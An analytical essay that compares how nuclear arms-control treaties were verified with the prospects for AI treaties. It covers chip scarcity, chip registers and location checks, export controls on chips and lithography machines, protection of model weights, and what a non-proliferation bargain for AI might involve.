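Much of the decline in nuclear testing came before negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing by the end of 1992, more than a year earlier. The treaty probably had more effect on France and China, which held their last tests in 1996, as the talks neared their end. China announced a moratorium when it held its last test that July.

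The moratorium that began in 1958 lasted less than three years. By contrast, none of the five nuclear-weapon states has openly tested since 1996, although the CTBT has never entered into force. Having signed the treaty makes a new test more embarrassing, and its sensor network makes a large one almost impossible to hide. But the five also have less need to test than they did in 1961, because they can now rely on past data and simulation. India and Pakistan have not tested since 1998, although neither has signed the treaty. Each has reason to expect that the other would respond to a test with its own.

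### Few attempts to cheat

A treaty can appear to work because nobody has noticed the cheating, so Baker looked at how often checks on nuclear treaties had missed a serious violation. There has been no known major failure in the strongest widely used system for each type of treaty: IAEA inspections with the Additional Protocol, inspections under the INF Treaty, START I and New START, and the CTBT's sensor network.

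Earlier systems were less reliable. Under the older IAEA agreement, inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, weapons research in Yugoslavia, and purchases for a weapons programme in South Korea. Some experts think that the agreement's negotiators relied on intelligence agencies to find secret plants and assumed that most states could not build them. But Baker found no attempt to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these inspections, which suggests that the inspections did protect declared sites.

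The stronger systems have faced few known attempts to cheat. Iran is the only state that Baker counts as pursuing nuclear weapons while both IAEA agreements applied. Inspectors took samples at three suspected sites there and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Under the three American–Russian treaties with extensive inspections, the only allegation of serious secret cheating concerns Russia's 9M729 missile. The test-ban sensors have detected six confirmed nuclear tests, all by one government, which announced them.

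A few successes are weak evidence that a system is reliable. If states had tried to cheat three times, a system that catches half of all attempts would have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three (0.5³). A system that catches 80% would catch all three about half the time. Any attempt that escaped notice is also missing from the record.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few weapons programmes have gone undiscovered. A state that builds a bomb for deterrence or prestige usually wants others to know about it, and of the ten states that have made nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them. States have also revealed old programmes after a change of leadership or circumstances, as Brazil and Libya did. These reasons are more convincing for finished bombs than for abandoned programmes or very small tests, which a government may have no reason to announce.

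The shortage of attempts to cheat also doesn't show why states complied. Good inspections may have deterred them, or they may not have wanted to cheat. The IAEA often takes a long time to decide whether a state has hidden anything. For 2021, it had yet to reach a conclusion about undeclared nuclear activities in 60 of the 132 states where both agreements were in force.

There is also uncertainty about past tests. In September 1979 an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light, typical of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, over the ocean south of Africa. The evidence is mixed on whether a party to the 1963 test ban had broken it. The CTBT network, which did not exist then, would be much better able to identify such an explosion today. But it could not settle the American accusation about China's activity in June 2020. That accusation became public after Baker had completed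 the review. Inspectors' loss of access in Iran since 2025 is a different kind of failure, because they know what they are unable to check.

### Scoring treaties by their design

Researchers can also compare how strict treaties' verification rules are, whether or not anyone has tried to cheat. The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University, has a database of arms control agreements for this purpose. In April 2026 about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students spent two days analysing its data, so their results are best treated as preliminary.

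Wan and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their level of oversight. At the highest level, an outside body can check what states report. Below that, states report on themselves without checks, or can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40% of the agreements have no oversight. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

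The team's definition of independent verification seems loose, because it includes New START, under which the two parties inspected each other. Counting agreements also gives a minor regional accord the same weight as the NPT. A count of new treaties misses improvements to old ones, such as the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which many states accepted during the 2000s.

Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. They considered six features:

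- the number of verification methods
- how much access inspectors get
- whether inspectors are independent
- whether inspections happen automatically
- provisions for national technical means
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover

The team chose how much weight to give each feature, and gave the most to the number of methods and the depth of access. Readers can try other weights with an online tool.

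| | Parties | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **START I** | United States and Soviet Union, later its successor states | 58.7 |
| **New START** | United States and Russia | 56.8 |
| **INF Treaty** | United States and Soviet Union, later its successor states | 53.7 |
| **Iran nuclear agreement of 2015** | Iran and six other powers | 48.8 |
| **Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights** | States in Europe and North America | 36.5 |
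| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Nearly 190 states | 18.8 |
| **Seabed Treaty** | More than 90 states | 13.8 |

The three treaties that began as agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia scored highest. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the parties' equal position, which let each demand strict checks from the other. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were many exceptions. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention covers some of the most dangerous weapons but has one of the lower scores.

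The scoring may reward complexity. New START replaced START I's many types of inspection with two more extensive ones, which Baker describes as streamlining. It also kept an exchange of missile-test data because some senators wanted it, although the treaty's negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, considered it unnecessary for verification. A score based partly on the number of methods could be lower because of the first decision and higher because of the second, even if neither affected the chance of catching a violation.

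A high score has not meant that a treaty would last. The four highest-scoring agreements in the table have all ended or collapsed, though START I ran its full term. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Seabed Treaty, which bans states from placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, are still in force. States may insist on strict verification mainly when they care about the weapon and distrust the other side, and they are also most likely to abandon a treaty under those conditions. The Seabed Treaty, by contrast, bans something that no nuclear-armed state has shown much interest in doing.

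## Does AI have the features that made these treaties checkable?

The treaties with the strictest verification covered things that inspectors could find, count or measure, such as missiles and plutonium. Whether AI has anything similar depends on which part of it a treaty would control.

A treaty could control military applications of AI, such as drones that choose their own targets. It could control the development of frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. Or it could control the inputs: chips, the data centres that house them, and model weights, which are the numbers a model learns when developers run vast amounts of data through it. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

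Arguments about AI treaties often concern only one of these targets. Lamberth and Scharre consider a complete ban on military AI unworkable, but think states could ban particular uses if the rules were clear and each side could check the other's compliance. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers limits on training frontier models, which monitors would check through the chips. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object to treating the spread of AI in general like the spread of nuclear weapons. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject treaties on all three targets, mainly because they expect China to cheat.

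| Feature | Nuclear technology | AI in 2026 | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarce input** | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, but the number needed for a given result keeps falling | Partial |
| **Few suppliers** | 31 countries have at some point been able to make the material | One company makes about 90% of the most advanced chips | Strong, for now |
| **Activity visible from afar** | Explosions and missile silos, but not small enrichment plants | The largest data centres, but not small ones or software | Partial |
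| **Countable units** | Missiles, warheads and kilograms | Chips, but not copies of a model | Strong for chips only |
| **Military use separable from civilian use** | With inspections | Hardly at all for models | Weak |
| **Known danger point** | A few kilograms of plutonium, or a self-sustaining chain reaction | None that experts agree on | Weak |
| **Holders that are states** | Yes, for weapons | Mostly private companies | Weak |

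### How scarce are the chips?

Nuclear weapons and advanced AI both depend on finite physical inputs that few actors control, as a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes. For AI, the main one is specialised chips. By 2025, the largest models had reached a training scale of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A widely used chip from 2022 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but achieves perhaps 40% of that in practice. One such chip completes about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a developer would need about 32,000 of them to train a model of that scale in that time. Newer chips are several times faster, but developers have also moved on to larger models.

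The supply of these chips is very concentrated. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors. It depends on machines from ASML, a Dutch company with no competitor at the most advanced level. Three companies make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. This part of the AI supply chain is more concentrated than nuclear technology has been for decades.

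Horowitz and Kahn expect this concentration to be temporary, because Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up. They also cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. But nuclear supplier controls slowed weapons programmes despite A.Q. Khan's smuggling network, so smuggling alone doesn't show that chip controls fail.

A more lasting difference is that the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little, while AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and modern designs still need several kilograms. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At the central estimate, the requirement falls by a factor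 of about 23 over three years, so the developer who needs 32,000 chips today would then need about 1,400 of the same chips. It would need about 220 if the halving time were five months, and about 5,400 if it were fourteen. A treaty based on the five-month estimate would therefore have to cover far smaller groups of chips than one based on the fourteen-month estimate.

Controls on chips also do nothing about models that are already public. Some developers publish the weights of their models, and these open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In 2024 Epoch AI found lags of five to 22 months, depending on the test. In late 2025, using a broader index of capability, it put the average lag at about three months. Both estimates predate the 2026 models, and a model that does well on tests may still be weaker in practice. The estimates suggest that keeping the best models closed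 delays the spread of a capability by between a few months and about two years, whereas supplier controls and inspections delayed some nuclear programmes by decades.

### What outsiders can see and count

Training on this scale is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computing used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, which amounts to about a millionfold increase. The largest AI data centres now have a capacity close to a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The 32,000 chips in the example, with their cooling, would draw about 45 megawatts. A small centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year can run on roughly 100 kilowatts, so a large training run is easier to notice than some of the nuclear plants that inspectors have missed.

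A developer could try to avoid notice by spreading its chips over many sites. If it divided them among 32 buildings, each building would draw about 1.4 megawatts and look like an ordinary commercial data centre. The chips would have to exchange data over long distances, which makes training slower and harder, though engineers are improving methods for training this way.

Satellites also can't show what a data centre is computing. American officials faced the same problem with nuclear plants. In documents quoted by Vaynman and Volpe, one official wrote in 1967 that the US could often find a facility through intelligence, but usually couldn't determine what went on inside without inspection.

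Chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium. They are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, whereas a large reprocessing plant could lose enough plutonium for a bomb without its accounts clearly showing the loss. In the example above, a cheat would have to divert tens of thousands of chips to train one large model. But manufacturers sell millions of AI chips a year to many owners, so monitors would need to track them at far more sites than the IAEA visits.

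### Civilian use, danger points and private owners

It is much harder to inspect what people do with a finished model. Dodge and Hochberg describe a model that writes a legal brief in the morning, drafts a phishing campaign at noon and helps design proteins in the evening, with "no inspectable change in inventury". (According to a footnote, an AI model largely wrote this part of their article.) This is a good reason to doubt any treaty that allows civilian uses of a model and forbids military ones. Dodge and Hochberg also say that computing and electricity supply can't be inspected or capped. That goes too far, because both depend on large physical installations.

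Nuclear treaties also had fairly clear thresholds for danger, such as the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium and the self-sustaining chain reaction that the CTBT would ban. Nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous, or whether any single figure could mark that threshold. A model can also improve after training. Daley notes that "reasoning" models gain new abilities when they use more computing on each answer, without a new training run. He therefore treats the size of a training run as a warning sign rather than a measure of capability.

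AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that governments develop and guard nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI and the American government has less control over them. Private ownership does not rule out a treaty, since the Chemical Weapons Convention already covers private chemical companies. But those companies mostly make products that someone could turn into a weapon, while an AI company may itself hold the most powerful system in the country. Daley expects laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers would have to carry out much of an AI agreement, and each has different secrets to protect.

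### Chips, models and weapons need separate answers

Chips, models and autonomous weapons score differently on Vaynman and Volpe's two tests, distinguishability and integration.

The same chip can train a model for a hospital or for an air force, so a treaty that restricted only military use of chips would be very hard to check. A treaty could avoid this problem by covering all training runs above a certain size, whatever their purpose. The CTBT similarly forbids every nuclear explosion, including peaceful ones, so nobody has to establish what an explosion was for. Inspectors would still have to distinguish a large training run from other work on the same chips, but that is a narrower technical problem.

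Monitoring would still put other secrets at risk. Daley notes that one group of chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Someone who monitored it could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading company organises its research. The inspected state must also consider what a rival with better AI could later infer from the same records. Daley considers large groups of chips harder to check than missile silos, which satellites can count, but easier than biotechnology, where weapons work can be hidden inside ordinary industry. He thinks monitoring should reveal only whether a state is complying, but he calls it conjecture that this could work against a hostile government.

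AI models do badly on both tests. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspectors would probably need to see a model's algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. Unlike a visit to a nuclear plant, this could expose weaknesses in many weapons and products at once. They conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would fail if it tried to inspect models. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a more hopeful approach, in which states agree beforehand which weights, code, data and logs to share, and use privacy protections for the rest. Its success depends on whether those protections can satisfy both sides.

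How easily a treaty on autonomous weapons could be checked depends partly on their size. Warships and cruise missiles are easy to recognise, and a treaty could limit their number, weight or payload. But their appearance doesn't show whether a person or a program selects the targets, and a software update could change that overnight. Small drones are harder to check because civilian and military versions look alike and both are widespread. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make larger weapons harder to recognise too. For example, an uncrewed cargo ship could carry hidden missile launchers.

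They propose that leading governments and companies form a cartel and require military AI to carry digital markers or run on separate chips and networks. They argue that leading states would benefit because visible weapons help deter rivals. Policy has separated military and civilian technology before, as when the superpowers moved their missiles into silos while space rockets stayed above ground. But each superpower had its own military reason to build silos, and governments have less reason to label software. A marker would also identify only the systems a state admits are military, and the lack of one would not prove that a system is civilian.

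### Is non-proliferation the wrong framework?

Horowitz and Kahn give three reasons why the nuclear regime is a poor model for AI. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear technology supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and matters to governments mainly because of the bomb. Second, AI has no input that a group of suppliers can reliably withhold, and they regard the nuclear regime as an export cartel that depends on such an input. Third, even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that is already widespread.

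Their first reason is a strong argument against any attempt to restrict AI in general. The second is weaker, because natural uranium is found in many countries, but the industrial capacity to enrich it is scarce, and chip-making capacity is scarce in much the same way. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can cause delays. Nuclear controls often did no more than that, though the delays were longer.

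The third reason can support a narrower treaty. If an old model gives little advantage, negotiators could ignore most AI and focus on the few developers able to train the next frontier model. This is the strongest reply to Horowitz and Kahn, because the nuclear comparison may hold for very large training runs even if it fails for AI in general. Daley does not address their article, but his main example fits this reply. In it, the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a set size on the chips the treaty covers. Only a handful of companies can carry out such a run, which needs chips, power and coordination and leaves evidence before the model is finished.

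Tracking chips would deal with less of the risk from AI than *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests. The post treats tracking one scarce resource, whether fissile material or chips, as enough to deal with nearly all the risk. Large training runs matter most while they produce the most dangerous models, but smaller developers can reach the same level later as computing requirements fall. Developers can also learn from a rival's finished model. Dodge and Hochberg say that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models, although the suppliers forbade it.

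The comparison therefore works better for giving warning of a new frontier model than for preventing the spread of an existing capability. Horowitz and Kahn mostly argue about preventing spread. They accept that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. If superintelligence did give such an advantage, warning before the end of a training run would matter much more, but the leading state would have less reason to give it.

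In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that many use it to explain what would not work for AI. Such comparisons can still be useful, because a negotiator who knows why inspectors can account for plutonium but not for software can avoid promising the wrong kind of inspection.

### What "reduction" could mean for software

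A missile destroyed under the INF Treaty could not be used again, but a company that deletes an AI model in front of inspectors may still have another copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors could not establish that the company had deleted every copy, and if it had published the weights, other people around the world would have copies too.

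Material accounting would not help either. Inspectors can look for missing plutonium after a theft, but copying a model leaves the original untouched. Daley therefore warns that detecting a forbidden training run only after the model has been copied provides information but no warning.

A treaty could instead reduce the number of chips that run the models. Chips limit how many copies can work at once, much as launchers limit how many missiles a state can fire in a first salvo. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips and each copy of a model needs eight, so it can run 12,500 copies. If inspectors watch it destroy half the chips, it can run 6,250. But if engineers then get each copy to run on four chips, the state can run 12,500 again. A fixed limit on chips would therefore allow more copies over time.

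Destroying AI chips would also harm civilians, because it would take computing away from hospitals, universities and businesses as well as armies. Nuclear reductions, by contrast, did not harm the power industry, and American reactors even burned fuel made from some 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium. Where AI is part of a physical weapon, a treaty could still reduce arms in the ordinary sense, by cutting the number of armed drones or missiles, whatever software they run.

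## What would a non-proliferation treaty for AI involve?

The nuclear non-proliferation system has four parts that negotiators could try to copy for AI. Suppliers restrict sales, inspectors account for nuclear material, nuclear-armed states promise not to transfer weapons, and states that give up the bomb get peaceful technology in return. The United States and a few allies already restrict sales of AI chips, though without a treaty. To build a treaty on those controls, governments would first have to agree on whom to deny access.

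### Terrorists or rival states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping the most dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. The United States and China would both keep advanced AI, and each would guard its own chips and model weights. The paper notes that the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet Union collapsed, because neither country would gain if someone stole them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope China will come to see AI chips the same way.

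They cite the NPT as a precedent, but that treaty is mainly about states. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) is closer to what they want. It requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups and to control the materials for making them. A similar rule for AI would not require China to accept a weaker position than the United States.

American chip controls aim instead to keep the best chips from China. When the government tightened them in November 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, said the best chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). China would hardly join a treaty with that aim. The nearest precedent is CoCom, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies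 withheld useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Hendrycks and colleagues partly mix the two aims, since their main example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that sends its chips on to China.

The controls that matter most depend on whether the treaty is aimed at states or terrorists. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so a shortage of chips can hold back a state. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it would hold back terrorists too, because the computing used to train a model correlates very closely with its test scores. But a terrorist group is more likely to use a stolen or published model, which might run on eight chips, or misuse a commercial service than to train a frontier model itself. Protecting model weights and screening users therefore matter more against terrorists than counting chips.

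### Controls on chips and chip-making machines

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of some chipmaking machines.

The most important of these machines use light to print circuits on silicon. The newest use extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength allows them to print the finest details. ASML has never shipped one of these newest machines to China, so Chinese factories rely on older deep ultraviolet machines. The factories can print finer patterns by exposing a layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

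IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that two Chinese memory chip makers have stockpiled enough of the older machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would therefore hurt them only slowly. A ban on maintenance would work faster, because without ASML's engineers their factories would produce more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months.

A bill in the US Congress, the Match Act, would exploit this dependence. As introduced in April 2026, it gave allies 150 days to match American restrictions or have the United States impose them. The Dutch government rejected this as a violation of its sovereignty. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put a softer version in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. This version would require American permission to service restricted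 machines instead of banning servicing outright. The United States would have to negotiate with its allies first but could still impose the controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group works by agreement among exporters, so a treaty modelled on it would need partners who are more willing than these allies.

A company can also use a chip without importing it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how Chinese companies that could no longer buy the best chips seemed free to rent time on them in data centres abroad. Demand fell in China and rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. This problem doesn't arise with uranium, because a state needs the metal itself to build a bomb.

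An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other restricted countries. If the data centre won't identify its customers, the exporter is presumed to know, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers later changes of use, such as when an owner starts renting to Chinese companies after importing the chips.

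The threshold equals the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. That is far too few to train a frontier model. A run that takes 32,000 such chips 90 days would take 750 of them more than ten years. A company that rented just under the limit at many data centres would have to link them digitally to train one model, and the rule adds together the computing power of linked data centres.

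### What the controls have slowed

Large quantities of chips appear to have reached China anyway. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with illegally diverting servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese firms, is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

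Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a post on X that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which exporters may not send to China (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). A post on X is weak evidence, and even if DePue is right, the companies may have rented the chips abroad.

The amount of computing that Chinese companies rent abroad suggests that the controls have some effect, because the companies would have less reason to rent if they could buy all the chips they wanted at home. Singh cites a forecast from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If the United States cut off remote access when it supplied a quarter, China would need a third more computing at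 home to replace it (25 ÷ 75).

No one knows how far Chinese AI would have advanced without the controls. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and such models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only months. The controls may therefore have limited China's computing power more than the quality of its best models. The controls have also never been as strict as those on weapons material. The Trump administration licensed some sales of the H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell, though Eastland reports that Nvidia has now stopped selling it to China.

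### Keeping a register of chips

Nuclear inspectors check what a state declares, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose something similar for chips. A seller would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and trusted owners would have to report every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres and watch them through tamper-evident cameras. They would also confirm the disposal of chips that owners declare broken or obsolete, since a smuggler could otherwise write off working chips and sell them.

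Random checks could detect a theft large enough to matter. Suppose someone diverts 32,000 chips, which is enough for the training run described earlier and 1% of the 3.2 million on the register. If inspectors then try to find 300 chips chosen at random from the whole register, they have about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing, because the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

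Honest record-keeping mistakes would make this harder. If they also affect 1% of chips, inspectors would expect to fail to find about three of the 300 without any theft and six with it. They could not reliably tell the two cases apart with a sample of that size, so they would need a larger sample or better records. Inspectors at a large plutonium plant have the same difficulty with measurement error.

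Chips can also help to report their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 4 milliseconds has come from no more than 400 km away. Delays on the route can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. By comparing reply times from several servers, officials could locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. That is usually enough to identify the country, though it might not distinguish Singapore from Malaysia, which are about a kilometre apart at one point. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but a smuggler who extracted the key could leave a cheap device at the declared address to reply in place of the missing chip.

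The Chip Security Act, which is also in the American defence bill, would require a way to check where exported chips are. The options include inspections, statements by companies and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March 2026 an industry association that includes Nvidia called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

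At the end of November, Nvidia announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software, which can show American auditors where Nvidia's processors are. This requirement makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, although a system that works with honest customers may not stop a determined smuggler.

The bill's wording may also leave gaps. The inspection option in the March version asks for "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a company can hide evidence if it knows when auditors are coming, so visits need to be random or at very short notice. The version she read also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

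American tracking would not amount to a treaty register, because it sends information to one government and leaves out chips that Chinese companies design and make at home. A treaty would need an international body to hold the records, or national registers that foreign inspectors could spot-check. Malaysia has taken a small step towards a national register. Its trade minister said in November that the country's data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

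Any register of chips would start out incomplete, because companies have already sold millions of them. The gap would shrink as those chips wear out or become obsolete, unlike plutonium, which stays usable for thousands of years. Inspectors would also need other methods to find out what the registered chips are computing.

### Guarding model weights

A government could promise not to transfer a frontier model, but thieves could still steal it. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect model weights well enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and disloyal employees. They consider protection against another superpower implausible, because it would take years and force companies to remove many foreign researchers. They say Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. The level of security they propose could support a treaty to keep models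 from terrorists, but it would not keep them from China.

Publishing a model's weights spreads it further than most thefts would, and the company cannot undo it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist. Most open-weight models would presumably remain legal. Governments would have to agree on a test for those skills, and a model that lacks them when tested could still gain them if someone trains it further. Horowitz and Kahn, writing in mid-2025, doubted whether AI gives unskilled people the knowledge to build biological weapons.

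American policy has moved away from controlling weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted exports of some model weights, but the government never enforced it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule formally removed that control. According to Singh, Chinese developers worry that Washington will restrict Chinese open-weight models instead. Such restrictions could limit the models' use in the United States but would not remove copies elsewhere.

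Guarding weights would not stop distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which DeepSeek is said to have done with Western models. Distillation may look like ordinary paid use to the company selling access. That company can check customers' identities and block suspicious patterns of use, but an imitator can spread its questions over many accounts. Distillation would help a state or a large company more than a terrorist group, because the imitator still needs chips and a capable model of its own.

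Distillation complicates any bargain based on access, because a country that buys answers from an AI model can use them to train a competing model. Buying electricity from a reactor does not teach a country how to build one.

### What states would get in return

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties, the OPCW, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates exports of arms and dual-use goods. One lesson is that agreements can attract members by sharing benefits. The IAEA helps its members with nuclear energy and the OPCW with peaceful chemistry, so an AI agreement might share safe applications of AI.

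The case studies show that these organisations offered benefits, but not that states joined to get them. North Korea joined the NPT and kept its reactor when it later left.

A state that gave up frontier training might receive a guaranteed supply of chips for running models, access to the best systems of the states that continued training, a share of the profits and help against AI-assisted cyberattacks. It would want a lot in return because frontier AI is commercially valuable, whereas most NPT members gave up only a weapon they did not want. The systems offered would also have to be better than the models anyone can download for free. If open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, a state could refuse to sign and lose little. The states that continued training could make their offer more attractive by no longer publishing strong models, but other governments would probably see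 that as pressure to join.

American policy towards the United Arab Emirates already includes something like the exchange. Legal 500 reports that American officials approve exports of advanced chips there by default, and that some approved companies need no licence. But this access depends on one government, which can withdraw it.

American rules have changed often enough to make other states cautious. The AI Diffusion Rule set up worldwide licensing in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned it four months later. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, bringing the total to about 45. American officials also claimed that existing rules had forbidden renting restricted computing power to Chinese companies since 2023, which National Law Review expected to surprise many of the firms involved. Chip designers from Israel,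 a close American ally, cannot qualify for one of the new categories of trusted company.

A treaty could make access a legal obligation and let a neutral panel settle disputes. Enforcement might still depend on the supplier. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that need regular authorisation and stop working without it. This would make smuggled chips less useful, but would let the supplier shut down a member's data centres during an unrelated dispute. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce that risk.

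Promises of protection would raise similar doubts. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear warheads on its territory after the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022.

### Who would count as a holder

The NPT defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before a fixed date. An AI treaty could give a similar status to states whose companies had trained a model above a certain size by a certain date. If negotiators announced the date in advance, companies would rush to train a large enough model in time. If they chose a date in the past, they would exclude countries that had invested heavily since then.

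It may also be unclear which state holds a model. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. The United States and China would qualify as holders under almost any definition, but Britain and France might not.

The IAEA's board is more flexible. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 of its 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22 to balance regions. The group of 13 can change, and it includes states such as Japan and Canada that have nuclear industries but no nuclear weapons. An AI organisation could reserve seats for leading makers of models, chips and chip-making machines.

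Taiwan makes most of the world's best AI chips, but it would be difficult to include in a treaty because it is not a member of the United Nations and China would object to its signing as a state. The IAEA inspects nuclear material in Taiwan under special arrangements, so negotiators might agree on similar arrangements for chip factories.

### Would it only protect the leaders?

A treaty that banned new frontier developers would preserve existing developers' lead. Negotiators could avoid this by letting members develop frontier AI if they promised to register their chips, guard their weights and withhold the most dangerous models from publication. That would be fairer, but the number of frontier developers could keep growing. If the treaty did ban new developers, other states would probably demand a firmer commitment from the leaders than Article VI of the NPT. For example, the treaty could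 expire after ten years unless the leaders had accepted limits on their own training.

Export controls also encourage rivals to develop substitutes, as Horowitz and Kahn warn. The Dutch government fears that the Match Act would speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. Supporters can answer that China was trying to make advanced chips long before 2022, and that although controls on chips encourage this effort, controls on chipmaking machines slow it. Still, the controls are likely to weaken over time, because each cut-off gives the buyer another reason to replace the supplier. A treaty that guaranteed chips to its members would give them less reason to build their own industries than an embargo does.

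Horowitz and Kahn add that if open-weight models are good enough for most business and military work, states will have less need for large stocks of controlled chips. This would weaken a treaty based on chip controls, although such a treaty might still slow the training of new frontier models.

Keeping advanced AI from other countries and terrorists would not slow the race between the United States and China, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect it to. They rely instead on deterrence, in which each side threatens to sabotage any attempt by the other to gain a decisive lead, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking data centres. This threat makes a shared register risky, because the register would show a rival where the data centres are. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that openness lets a state prove that a data centre only serves ordinary customers and so poses no danger. Some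 governments may not believe that, because nuclear sites in Iran were bombed even though they had been declared.

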